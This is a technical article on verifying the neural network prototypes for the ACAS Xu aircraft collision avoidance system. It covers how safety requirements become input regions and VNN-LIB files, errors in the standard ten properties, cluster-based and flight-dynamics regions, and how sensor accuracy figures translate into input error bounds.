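# Verifying neural network controllers in aircraft sensing systems: input regions, sensor noise and certification

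## The networks that advise aircraft, and what a proof about them states

An airborne collision avoidance system detects nearby aircraft, predicts whether any will come dangerously close, and recommends a manoeuvre to prevent it. It is the last layer of protection against a mid-air collision, after route planning and air traffic control, and it acts mostly in the final minute before the aircraft would meet. The aircraft carrying the system is called the ownship, and the other is called the intruder. Designers usually measure failure by the near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which the two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically.

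In the 2010s engineers began trying neural networks for the decision step of such a system. A neural network is a function with thousands of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure fits to examples. People can tell almost nothing about how the function behaves by reading those numbers, which is a problem in aviation, where regulators want evidence about every safety-critical part. One response is verification, in which a computer program proves that the network's output is acceptable for every input in a stated region. The same problem arises for other experimental networks, such as those that steer an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images, but much of the research concerns a single prototype for ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft.

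Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trace ACAS Xu back to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners carry today. TCAS applies hand-written rules to straight-line projections of each aircraft's path. A small change to one rule can shift the collision risk and the number of nuisance alerts in ways that are hard to predict, so improving TCAS is slow. For its successor, ACAS X, designers built a probabilistic model of how encounters unfold, assigned a penalty to each outcome, and had a computer derive the best advisory (the recommended manoeuvre) for each situation. ACAS Xa is the version for airliners. ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft, which often climb less well, so it recommends turns as well as climbs and descents.

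### From the sensors to the turn

The decision step receives only processed sensor data. The ownship sends out a radio interrogation, and the intruder's transponder replies with its identity and its altitude, which is given in rounded steps. The delay before the reply gives the distance. Bearing is harder to measure. The equipment estimates it from differences in signal amplitude and phase, and the errors tend to persist from one reading to the next. Many aircraft also broadcast their satellite-derived position through a service called ADS-B, and ACAS Xu can add an on-board radar for intruders that have no transponder.

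A state estimator then combines successive readings into an estimate of positions and speeds, usually with a Kalman filter, which weighs each new reading against a prediction made from the earlier ones. The estimator in ACAS X outputs a set of weighted possible states, whereas TCAS works from a single best estimate. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes how ACAS X then chooses an advisory. The system scores every advisory in each sampled state, multiplies each score by that state's weight, adds up the results for each advisory, and issues the one with the best total.

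This rule affects what a proof establishes, because a proof about a network normally concerns one execution on one state. Suppose a verifier has proved that "strong right" gets the best score everywhere in some region. If all the sampled states lie in that region and no weight is negative, "strong right" also has the best weighted total, since it scores at least as well as its rivals in every term of the sum. If a few samples fall outside the region, the proof no longer determines which advisory the system issues.

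In the design that Julian and colleagues describe, the software also adjusts the scores after the network produces them. For example, it marks down "clear of conflict" when the previous advisory was a strong turn, so that an alert does not end too early. With several intruders, it computes scores for each one separately and merges them. A proof about the network's raw scores does not by itself cover these steps.

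A remote pilot or an autopilot then flies the manoeuvre. Under the standard, the response to a first advisory should come within 5 seconds. *Remote pilot modelling for evaluation of ACAS Xu* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2023) cites trials in which human pilots took about 2.8 seconds on average, with individual responses ranging from under 1 second to more than 10. The geometry changes as the aircraft turns, and a second later the network runs again on new sensor readings.

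### A table of scores and the 45 networks that approximate it

The scores come originally from a Markov decision process, a model made up of states, actions, rewards and the probability of reaching each next state. For collision avoidance the rewards are mostly penalties: a large one for an NMAC, smaller ones for alerts and for reversing an earlier advisory. Dynamic programming solves the model by applying one update over and over, which Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, write as

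Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, R is the immediate reward, T is the probability that s′ comes next, and γ is a discount factor that makes the process converge. The sum runs over all next states and the maximum over all next actions. The value of an advisory is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, assuming the best choices afterwards.

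The result is a table, which took hundreds of gigabytes in its full version for the horizontal half of ACAS Xu, the part that recommends turns. Keeping fewer states where the values vary smoothly reduced it to 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which still fill over 2 GB. Julian and colleagues put the comfortable limit for older certified avionics at about 120 MB, and certifying new computer hardware is slow and expensive, so they trained a neural network to reproduce the table. Training tries to reduce a measure of error called the loss function, and theirs penalised mistakes more heavily when they could change which advisory ranked best. One large network needed only 2.4 MB and disagreed with the table about the best advisory in 2.02% of the tabulated states, or about 2.4 million, though in many of these two advisories may score almost equally.

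The large network took fifty times as long to evaluate as the table, which was too slow for old processors that must handle up to 30 intruders every second. Splitting it into 45 small networks, only one of which runs for any given state, removed the delay.

Researchers in verification mostly use the set of 45 described by Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, the paper that introduced a verifier of that name. Its seven inputs are these:

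| Input | Meaning | Unit | Range or values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | ft | 0 to 60,760 |
| θ | angle to the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | rad | −π to π |
| ψ | intruder's heading relative to the ownship's heading | rad | −π to π |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | ft/s | 100 to 1,200 |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | ft/s | 0 to 1,200 |
| τ | time until loss of vertical separation | s | 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 |
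| a_prev | previous advisory | none | one of the five advisories |

The maximum distance is ten nautical miles. Angles are measured counter-clockwise, so a positive θ means the intruder is on the left. The five advisories are clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3.0 degrees per second).

Each network takes only the first five inputs. The other two, the previous advisory and the time τ until the aircraft lose vertical separation, select which network runs. Five possible previous advisories and nine listed values of τ make 45 combinations. After a "weak left", with τ at 5 seconds, the system uses N₂,₃, the network for the second advisory and the third time value. No network matches a τ of 7 seconds, so the system needs a rounding rule. In HorizontalCAS, an open-source imitation of the system, Julian and Kochenderfer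 round down to the next listed value. Later papers do not all give the same list of times (one has 50 in place of 40), so comparing results requires checking which list applies.

Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units, 300 in all. A unit forms a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear function, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The five output values are the scores. Each network has 13,305 adjustable numbers. All 45 networks together have about 600,000, a thousandth of what the table holds, and take up under 3 MB. Readers can easily confuse the sign of the scores, because the lowest score marks the best advisory in the Reluplex set, while Julian and colleagues pick the highest.

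### What is standardised and what is a prototype

The standardised ACAS Xu uses lookup tables instead of these networks. Stroeve and colleagues report that the tables, which store the system's scores, total 5 GB and are distributed by RTCA, the American body that writes avionics standards. Riedel (2025), in *A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, also describes the ACAS X systems as consulting a lookup table during flight. The standard dates from 2020, when the European body EUROCAE published its *Minimum Operational Performance Standard (MOPS) for ACAS Xu* (2020). According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), ACAS Xu did not yet have approval for European airspace in April 2025, and the only airborne collision avoidance systems mandated in Europe were TCAS II and ACAS Xa/Xo, the version for crewed aircraft. Unmanned Airspace's *FAA releases TSOs for detect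 and avoid and air-to-air radar systems* reports that the US aviation regulator has issued equipment standards that include a class of radar meant to support ACAS Xu.

The 45 networks are therefore a research prototype, trained on an early version of the table and covering only turns. Neither a fault in them nor a proof about them applies to equipment in use on aircraft. They matter because they are public, realistic in size and small enough to analyse. Verification researchers still test new methods on them, as in *MUC-G4* (2025).

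### What simulation can and cannot rule out

Aviation already judges collision avoidance logic by simulating a very large number of encounters. Riedel describes the usual method, which is to run the same encounters with and without the system and compare how often the aircraft come too close. Julian and colleagues tested their large network in 1.5 million encounters with varied geometry and sensor noise. The probability of a near midair collision (NMAC) was 1.27 in 10,000 with the network, against 1.55 with the table. In a later simulation of 10 million encounters, the first version of the small networks did worse than an updated table (1.85 against 1.47 in 10,000), and their rate fell to 1.45 only after changes to the training.

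So simulation is good at estimating rates and at comparing two designs under realistic noise, but it cannot show that a fault is absent. If 1.5 million independent simulated encounters had produced no instance of some fault, we could conclude with 95% confidence that the fault occurs in fewer than about 2 per million of the encounters the simulator generates. A type of encounter that the simulator rarely generates could still trigger the fault every time.

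The inputs are continuous, so any finite set of tests leaves gaps between the tested points, and even a large set leaves wide ones. If 1.5 million test points were spread evenly over the five inputs of one network, there would be about 17 values per input, with gaps of some 3,800 ft in distance. An encounter passes through many states, so each one might supply a hundred points. That would give 43 values per input, but the gaps in distance would still be over 1,400 ft, nearly three times the horizontal limit for an NMAC. These figures cover only one of the 45 networks. They are a rough guide, because real test sets do not follow a grid and concentrate on likely or dangerous geometries.

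This problem is milder for the table. A state between tabulated points takes the scores of the nearest one, so checking every entry would in principle cover every state. A network computes new scores for each state in between, and matching the table at the tabulated points does not determine those scores. Katz and colleagues give this as their reason for verifying the networks, since 1.5 million simulated encounters are "insufficient for proving that faulty behaviors do not exist" in a continuous function.

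### Properties, counterexamples and verdicts

A property is a statement that every input in a given region produces an output in an allowed set. A counterexample is an input in the region whose output is outside that set. One example small enough to check by hand is a network with one input x and two ReLU units, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The network's output y is the sum of these two values.

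In the region from x = −1 to x = 1, the property "y is at most 1" is true, because the output is x when x is positive and −x when x is negative, and neither exceeds 1. The proof doesn't cover x = 1.2, which is outside the region and gives an output of 1.2. The property "y is at least 0.001" is false in the same region, with x = 0 as a counterexample. Only a thousandth of the region violates it, so a thousand random tests would have about a 37% chance of missing every counterexample.

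A verifier searches the region for an input whose output lies outside the allowed set. If it finds one, it returns the counterexample; if it establishes that none exists, the property holds. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. A tool that reported "proved" after a thousand clean tests would be unsound. A tool that only bounds each unit separately is sound but incomplete. It finds that each of the two units outputs at most 1, concludes that y is at most 2, and returns "unknown" because it cannot confirm the true bound of 1. Treating positive and negative x as separate cases proves that bound, and Reluplex gets its completeness from case splits of this kind. Even a complete verifier can reach a time limit without a verdict. Soundness matters more for certification, because a false "proved" could put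 a dangerous network into an aircraft, whereas an "unknown" wastes time and perhaps a usable network.

The property in this example is open-loop, meaning that it concerns a single execution of the network. Another open-loop property, one of the ten that Katz and colleagues checked, is that the network advises "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties "sanity checks", which ought to hold but do not ensure that the aircraft stay apart. A closed-loop property concerns the network and aircraft together over time, and the obvious one is that no NMAC occurs. Two aircraft flying head-on at the top speeds in the table close the full ten miles in about 25 seconds. In that time the system issues about 25 advisories, any of which may reverse the last. Each new advisory or drop in τ can also switch control to a different network.

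Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found closed-loop failures in these same networks, even with perfect sensors and instant compliance with every advisory. Closed-loop proofs still need open-loop results. Julian and Kochenderfer's method, for instance, first uses a verifier to bound which advisories the network can give in each small region of states, then computes where the aircraft can go under those advisories.

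## Writing a safety requirement as a region of input values

A verifier cannot check a requirement such as "if the intruder is directly ahead and closing, do not advise clear of conflict" until someone decides how far off the nose still counts as "directly ahead", and at which distances and speeds the rule applies. The verifier does not check whether these choices are sensible, so it can prove a statement that fails to capture the intended requirement.

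### From a sentence to inequalities

Property 3 of the ten that Katz and colleagues checked is a formal version of this sentence. Its input region has five parts:

| Part of the requirement | Inequality | In everyday units |
|---|---|---|
| the intruder is near | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 | about a quarter to a third of a mile |
| it is directly ahead | −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 | within 3.4 degrees of the nose |
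| it is moving towards the ownship | ψ ≥ 3.10 | within 2.4 degrees of the opposite heading |
| the ownship is fast | v_own ≥ 980 | at least 581 knots |
| the intruder is fast | v_int ≥ 960 | at least 569 knots |

The requirement sets no upper limit on the last three inputs, so their upper limits are the maximums of their ranges, 3.141592 rad for ψ and 1,200 ft/s for both speeds. The lowest score marks the best advisory, and clear of conflict must not have it. The requirement is met if any of the four turns has the lowest score instead.

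A box is a region in which every input has its own fixed limits. Boxes are simple to write and check, but few requirements have that shape. Suppose a requirement covered intruders within 100 ft of the ownship's line of flight. The sideways offset is ρ sin θ, so the largest permitted angle would fall from 0.067 rad at 1,500 ft to 0.056 rad at 1,800 ft. A box with a constant limit of 0.06 rad would leave out some states within 100 ft of the line at 1,500 ft and include some beyond 100 ft at 1,800 ft.

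Most verifiers read properties in a text format called VNN-LIB. Each file describes the counterexample to look for, so its output conditions negate the requirement. Property 3 is shown below in the notation that *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) uses to illustrate version 1.0 of the format. X0 to X4 are the five inputs in the order of the table, and Y0 is the score for "clear of conflict".

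```
; input region
(assert (and (>= X0 1500)  (<= X0 1800)))
(assert (and (>= X1 -0.06) (<= X1 0.06)))
(assert (and (>= X2 3.10)  (<= X2 3.141592)))
(assert (and (>= X3 980)   (<= X3 1200)))
(assert (and (>= X4 960)   (<= X4 1200)))

; forbidden output: no turn beats clear of conflict
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
(assert (<= Y0 Y2))
(assert (<= Y0 Y3))
(assert (<= Y0 Y4))
```

With these inequalities, a tie for the lowest score counts as a violation, which is the cautious choice. Property 5, which requires "strong right" to be best, fails if any of the other four advisories beats it, so its file needs an "or" in place of the four separate lines. The limits above are in feet and radians for readability, but many networks take rescaled inputs, and their files must contain the rescaled limits.

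### What the region of property 3 contains

Multiplying the share of each input's range gives the share of the whole input box:

300/60,760 × 0.12/6.283 × 0.0416/6.283 × 220/1,100 × 240/1,200 ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁸

That is about 2.5 parts in 100 million. By the time the aircraft reach this region, it is too late for a good advisory to prevent a collision. If it weren't, the region could matter despite its size. The closing speed is between 1,940 and 2,400 ft/s, so the aircraft pass each other 0.6 to 0.9 seconds later. Even an instant strong turn would move the ownship less than 25 ft sideways in that time. If the two are at the same height, an NMAC will occur regardless of what the network advises.

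The system also runs only once a second, and the distance shrinks by at least 1,940 ft between runs. Only about one in seven head-on encounters at these speeds would therefore have a run inside the 300 ft band. A proof of property 3 is useful evidence that the network has no patch of unexpected outputs where an alert is obviously needed, but it is very weak evidence that the aircraft will stay apart.

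### The ten properties

The other nine also come from expert judgement. Julian and Kochenderfer, who helped write them, had also helped build the networks. The table groups the properties by the kind of behaviour they require. "COC" stands for clear of conflict. An input without a stated limit covers its full range. N₁,₁ is the network for a previous advisory of COC and τ = 0.

| Kind | No. | Input region | Required output | Verdicts in 2017 | Share of input box |
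|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant intruder, no needless alert | 1 | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | COC score at most 1,500 | proved on 41 networks, no verdict on 4 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| | 2 | same as property 1 | COC not the worst | proved on 1, false on 35 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| | 6 | ρ from 12,000 to 62,000; θ ≥ 0.7 or θ ≤ −0.7; ψ ≤ −π + 0.005 | COC best | proved on N₁,₁ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| | 10 | ρ ≥ 36,000; θ ≥ 0.7; ψ ≤ −π + 0.01; v_own ≥ 900; v_int ≥ 600 | COC best | proved on N₄,₅ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
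| Intruder close ahead, some alert | 3 | as above | COC not best | proved on 42 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| | 4 | ρ from 1,500 to 1,800; θ within ±0.06; ψ = 0; v_own ≥ 1,000; v_int from 700 to 800 | COC not best | proved on 42 | 0 |
| Intruder to one side, a particular turn | 5 | ρ from 250 to 400; θ from 0.2 to 0.4; ψ ≤ −π + 0.005; both speeds ≤ 400 | strong right best | proved on N₁,₁ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| | 9 | ρ from 2,000 to 7,000; θ from −0.4 to −0.14; ψ ≤ −π + 0.01; both speeds ≤ 150 | strong left best | proved on N₃,₃ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
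| Large vertical separation, limits on turning | 7 | the whole box | neither strong turn best | no verdict on N₁,₉ | 1 |
| | 8 | θ ≤ −0.75π; ψ within ±0.1; both speeds ≥ 600 | COC or weak left best | false on N₂,₉ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |

The choice of network can express part of a requirement. The inequalities in properties 7 and 8 don't include vertical separation, but the properties apply to N₁,₉ and N₂,₉, the networks for a τ (time until loss of vertical separation) of 100 seconds.

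For most of the 45 networks, properties 3 and 4 are the only proved statements about which advisory may rank first, and together they cover 2.5 parts in 100 million of the input box. Property 1 covers more, but it only limits the raw score for clear of conflict, which can be below 1,500 and still lose to a turn with a lower score. Coverage is highest for N₁,₁, because of property 6, but is still only about one part in 2,000. Property 7 would have covered the whole input box for one network, but Reluplex ran out of time on it. Volume is a crude measure because real encounters are not spread evenly over the box, but these shares are so small that the proofs leave nearly all of each network's behaviour unverified.

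### Errors in the ten properties

When a requirement is too strict or its region too large, verification usually produces a counterexample, which someone then examines. Property 2 requires only that clear of conflict not rank last among the five advisories when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks. Katz and colleagues later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, and all 36 are used when that advisory was a turn. That explains why a turn might rank first, but it does not by itself explain why clear of conflict ranks last, behind turns in both directions, and they offer no further argument.

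Property 8 also produced a counterexample, but in this case the network was wrong. It disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to reproduce, and simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, so the developers planned to retrain it. A counterexample shows that the network and the requirement conflict, but developers need another reference, here the table, to determine which is wrong.

Later users have tended to adopt the properties without these judgements. MathWorks' *Define and Verify AI Constituent Requirements for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example for its software, uses all ten as the performance requirement for the networks. The original 45 networks cannot meet that requirement because of the known failures of properties 2 and 8. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes property 2 as forbidding clear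 of conflict to be the best advisory, where the original forbids it to be the worst. Taken literally, the new wording would make it unsafe to give no alert about a slow aircraft nine miles away. No verifier could flag this discrepancy, because both versions are well-formed, so someone has to compare the file with the original sentence.

The set of networks a property is tested on can also change. Katz and colleagues excluded three networks from property 3, those for a previous advisory of clear of conflict and a τ of 60, 80 or 100 seconds. They don't say why, but it is probably because the aircraft will have passed each other within a second, long before they lose vertical separation, so no alert is needed. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the yearly competition for verifiers now tests properties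 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. This does no harm in a test of software speed, but a counterexample to property 3 on one of those three networks would not indicate a fault.

Comparing the limits with the definitions of the inputs reveals some errors. Property 6 extends to 62,000 ft, although the networks' range ends at 60,760 ft. A proof that covers the extra 1,240 ft is still valid, but a counterexample found there would be meaningless. The same comparison can reveal a more dangerous error, an empty region. If someone typed ψ ≥ 3.15 in property 3, no input could satisfy it because ψ cannot exceed π, and the verifier would correctly report that the region contains no counterexample. One can also detect an empty region by asking the verifier for any input in it, with no condition on the output.

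Boxes also include states that cannot occur. Properties 7 and 8 start at a distance of zero, where the two aircraft would be in the same place and the angle between them would be meaningless. Several others allow an intruder speed of zero, which is possible for a helicopter but not for an aeroplane. Properties 1 and 2 combine an ownship speed of at least 1,145 ft/s, faster than sound at sea level, with an intruder speed of at most 36 knots. That combination is possible in principle but odd for an unmanned aircraft. Somebody probably chose round numbers in rescaled units and converted them afterwards, which would explain the distance limit of 55,947.691 ft. People usually notice such states only when one appears as a counterexample and someone who knows aircraft examines it.

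The opposite error, making the region too small, leads to a proof, which gives people little reason to check the region again. In property 3, ψ runs from 3.10 to 3.141592. Headings wrap around at π, so an intruder with ψ at −3.12 is about 2.5 degrees from one at 3.12 and equally close to head-on, but it lies outside the region. The region omits half of the headings that the written requirement describes, and covering them takes a second box from −π to −3.10. Property 6 handles the same problem correctly for θ by splitting the arc behind the aircraft into two intervals joined by "or". In property 4, ψ must be exactly zero, so the region has no volume and excludes even a reading of 0.001 rad.

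This is hard to see from the informal descriptions because they are much broader than the inequalities. Property 6 is described as applying "if the intruder is sufficiently far away", but it covers only relative headings within 0.3 degrees of opposite, on one side, or about one in 1,250 of all headings. There are also gaps between the properties. For example, none of the ten forbids the network from advising "clear of conflict" when a fast intruder is 1,801 ft dead ahead. Plotting the regions on one diagram or adding up their volumes as in the table reveals such gaps, but running the verifier does not.

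### Regions from clusters of data

Regions can be derived from the training data instead of expert judgement. In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) start with inputs whose correct advisory is known and group them with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. They begin with as many clusters as there are advisories, then keep splitting any cluster that contains inputs with different correct advisories until each cluster has only one. They assume that all points close to the centre of such a cluster should receive its advisory, including points whose correct advisory isn't already known.

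The correct advisory may change near the edge of a cluster. Gopinath and colleagues therefore reduce each cluster's radius from the largest distance between its inputs and the centre to the average distance, r. They also prefer dense clusters, in which many known inputs lie close together. For each wrong advisory, the verifier then searches for a point within r of the centre where that advisory scores at least as well as the correct one. Ruling out only some of the wrong advisories can still be useful, for instance by establishing that the network never advises "strong left" in a region where "strong right" is correct.

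These regions are diamond-like shapes rather than boxes. The clustering uses ordinary straight-line distance, which would give a five-dimensional ball, but Reluplex can handle only linear constraints. For the proof, Gopinath and colleagues therefore replace the ball with the set of points whose absolute differences from the centre add up to at most r across the five inputs. This diamond lies wholly inside the ball, so any counterexample found in it is also inside the cluster. (Their paper prints the inequality between the two distances the wrong way round, but the conclusion is right.) However, in five dimensions the diamond fills only about 5% of the ball, so a "safe" verdict does not cover the other 95%.

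Clustering about 2.66 million labelled inputs for one ACAS Xu network produced 7,100 clusters with more than one member, and the verifier ran on the 40 densest. It fully proved 18, ruled out some of the wrong advisories for another 9, found counterexamples for 6, and reached no result for 3. The paper does not account for the other 4.

The networks' developers said that a counterexample mattered only if it shared its relative heading and both speeds with nearby inputs that the network handled correctly. With those three values fixed, two of the six clusters had no counterexamples left. The developers accepted the remaining counterexamples as genuine errors but thought them unimportant because they occurred at short range or near the border between two advisories.

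The method finds regions that no expert would have thought to list, and Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, expect them to be larger than the regions in local robustness checks, which cover a set distance around a single point. Its coverage is low, however. Only 18 of 7,100 clusters were proved, a quarter of one percent, and the densest clusters are where the network had the most data to learn from. The labels are also a weakness. If the data are unrepresentative, as Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge, a cluster's label and the network's output can match and both be wrong, and the verifier will then prove that the network gives the wrong advisory throughout the region.

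### Regions from flight dynamics

A third approach is to calculate, from the aircraft's motion, where an advisory is dangerous. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) does this for VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system that recommends climbs and descents. The relevant inputs are the intruder's relative altitude h, the two aircraft's climb rates, and τ, which here means the time until the aircraft lose *horizontal* separation. Nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, choose among advisories such as "do not climb" and "climb at least 1,500 ft/min".

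Suppose the ownship's climb rate is v₀, and the advisory calls for a rate of at least v, with an acceleration of at least a. An ownship that does the minimum follows this path:

h(t) = ½at² + v₀t, while t < (v − v₀)/a
h(t) = vt − (v − v₀)²/2a, afterwards

Suppose an ownship descending at 30 ft/s receives "climb at least 1,500 ft/min" (25 ft/s) and accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity, about 8 ft/s². It keeps sinking for 3.7 seconds and drops 56 ft. It reaches the required climb rate 6.8 seconds after it starts accelerating, when it is still 17 ft below its starting height. An intruder in level flight that arrives at that moment must be more than 117 ft below the ownship's starting height to keep the 100 ft of vertical separation. An intruder above the path does not count as safe, because the ownship may climb faster than the minimum.

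The networks have no input for horizontal closing speed, so the calculation cannot determine when the intruder will be clear again. Julian and colleagues assume the worst case, in which it never is, and require vertical separation from time τ onward. In the example, an intruder that arrives within the first 3.7 seconds must be more than 156 ft below the starting height, because the ownship has not yet reached its lowest point.

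A region calculated this way is too pessimistic because it assumes a single advisory for the whole encounter, while the real system can change the advisory a second later. Julian and colleagues therefore use "safeable" regions, an idea from earlier work on the lookup tables. An advisory is safeable in a given state if the ownship can follow it until the next decision and some later advisory, either a stronger one or a reversal, can still prevent an NMAC. The property to check is that the network never gives an unsafeable advisory when a safeable one exists. If this holds everywhere, each decision leaves at least one advisory that can still prevent an NMAC, so an intruder that starts in a safeable position never comes too close. The search excludes states in which every advisory is unsafeable, because no choice by the network could help there.

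The borders of these regions are parabolas that depend on the climb rate, and Reluplex accepts only straight lines, so the regions need three changes:

1. The ownship's climb rate, from −100 to 100 ft/s, becomes 100 ranges of 2 ft/s each, and each range uses its worst case.
2. Straight segments replace each curve. These are either chords, which join points on the curve, or tangents, whichever makes the unsafeable region larger.
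3. The region becomes a series of thin slices in τ, each with one sloping lower limit and one sloping upper limit on h.

The result was 42,032 separate queries, of which 3,957 (9.4%, though the paper prints 9.14%) produced a counterexample. In most, the network advised clear of conflict when it should have alerted, and they were most common when about seven seconds remained. Because the unsafeable region was enlarged, a slice without counterexamples is truly free of them, but a counterexample may fall in the added margin and be harmless. A fair number of the 3,957 could be harmless for this reason, because Reluplex tends to return points on the border of a region, where the margin lies. Checking each counterexample against the original curved path would separate the real failures from the rest.

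Of the three sources, flight dynamics is the most convincing for safety because it is the only one in which the region follows from the aim of keeping the aircraft apart. The region also covers every state in which the network has a meaningful choice, which removes the gaps between hand-picked boxes. However, it depends on a model of the ownship's response, so it does not account for a pilot who reacts later, or an aircraft that accelerates less strongly, than the model assumes. Hand-written properties remain worth checking because they take little effort and can catch gross faults early.

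### Requirements that compare two executions

Every property so far concerns one run of one network, but some requirements compare two runs. Monotonicity, for example, requires that a certain output never fall, or never rise, when one input rises and the others stay the same. In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue treat such requirements as hyperproperties, which are properties of several runs taken together. These can apply to all possible inputs, so nobody has to pick a small region first.

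Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB could not express this, because a file could refer to only one network with one input and one output. According to Roy and colleagues, researchers worked around this limit by merging two copies of a network into one larger model before verification. The verifier could not detect that the two halves were identical, so it repeated work on each, and the merged model was not the one that would run on the aircraft. Ladner and colleagues describe a similar workaround for a test case based on a camera-guided taxiing controller. The controller's allowed output depends on its input, so the test case's designers added a connection that carries the inputs through to the output.

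In version 2.0 a file declares its networks by name, and it can state that two of them are the same model. Suppose the requirement is that moving the intruder farther away, with everything else unchanged, never makes the score for clear of conflict worse. In version 2.0 the core of the file would be:

```
(declare-network near
  (declare-input  X float32 [1,5])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,5]))
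(declare-network far
  (equal-to near)
  (declare-input  U float32 [1,5])
  (declare-output V float32 [1,5]))

(assert (<= X[0,0] U[0,0]))   ; the second intruder is no closer
(assert (== X[0,1] U[0,1]))   ; same bearing
(assert (== X[0,2] U[0,2]))   ; same relative heading
(assert (== X[0,3] U[0,3]))   ; same ownship speed
(assert (== X[0,4] U[0,4]))   ; same intruder speed
(assert (> V[0,0] Y[0,0]))    ; yet clear of conflict scores worse
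```

A complete file would also include the range of each input. "Equal-to" means both names refer to the same model file, so a verifier can reuse results from one copy for the other. "Isomorphic-to" is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

The 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity tests on 31 ACAS Xu networks, available only in version 2.0. The organisers' report does not yet describe the exact properties, so the file above is only an illustration, and an expert would need to review it before use. Julian and colleagues found that the policy behind VerticalCAS tends to advise clear of conflict when an NMAC is imminent and unavoidable, since an alert would then achieve nothing. Such a policy breaks the rule at very short range, where clear of conflict scores well at first and then gets worse as the intruder moves away.

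Version 2.0 also defines precisely what a file means. The first version had no formal grammar, and different tools accepted slightly different files. It also could not state whether numbers were exact or rounded, even though verifiers often reason about exact real numbers and the computer that runs the network rounds them. The new version adds a formal grammar and number types (the "float32" above), and Roy and colleagues formalised its rules in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments. All the tests in the competition's main track now come in both versions, and the organisers hope to drop the old one next year.

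The new grammar allows addition, subtraction and multiplication, but not sine or cosine. A 100 ft corridor along the ownship's line of flight is defined using the offset ρ sin θ, so it must still be converted into boxes or sloping lines before a verifier can process it.

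## Turning a sensor's stated accuracy into input bounds

The regions in the previous section describe the aircraft's true positions, but a network runs on measured values. An intruder at 1,790 ft might produce a reading of 1,950 ft. That reading lies outside the region of property 3, so the proof does not cover the advisory that the aircraft receives. Covering it requires an error bound for each input, which is the largest assumed difference between the measured and true values. Sensor standards rarely state this bound directly.

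### What the accuracy figures mean

The US regulation for ADS-B transmitters, eCFR's *§ 91.227 Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements*, requires an aircraft's position accuracy to be better than 0.05 nautical miles, or 304 ft. ForeFlight's *What causes a DUAL XGPS170 to show a GPS accuracy of 30m* explains that accuracy of this kind is the radius of a circle around the reported position that has a 95% chance of containing the true one. It is therefore not a maximum error, and at the minimum standard one reading in twenty may be off by more than 304 ft.

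Aircraft broadcast their position accuracy as a numbered category. ForeFlight lists category 8, the minimum for ADS-B airspace, as 30 to 92.6 m, category 9 as 10 to 30 m, and category 10 as 3 to 10 m. A system could use a tighter bound for an intruder that reports a better category, but a proof made in advance has to assume the worst category the system will accept.

The same regulation also sets a larger radius of 0.2 nautical miles (1,215 ft). The probability that the true position lies farther than this from the reported one must be at most one in ten million, per flight hour or per reading. Either radius could serve as the error bound. A proof that uses 304 ft leaves out up to 5% of readings, and an encounter with 25 readings will probably include at least one of those. Using 1,215 ft covers almost all readings, but the circle has sixteen times the area, and the network may not behave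 acceptably throughout it.

Delay adds to both figures. Up to 2.0 seconds may pass between measuring a position and transmitting it, and the aircraft must correct for all but 0.6 seconds of that delay by projecting its position forward. An intruder flying at 960 ft/s covers 576 ft in 0.6 seconds, nearly twice the 95% radius. The direction of this error is known, because an approaching intruder is closer than reported.

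When an intruder sends only transponder replies, its transponder is meant to wait a fixed time before answering. International standards allow that wait to vary by a quarter of a microsecond in newer equipment and half a microsecond in older equipment. Radio signals travel 984 ft per microsecond, and the measured delay covers the trip in both directions, so this variation alone can make the measured distance wrong by 123 ft with newer equipment or 246 ft with older equipment.

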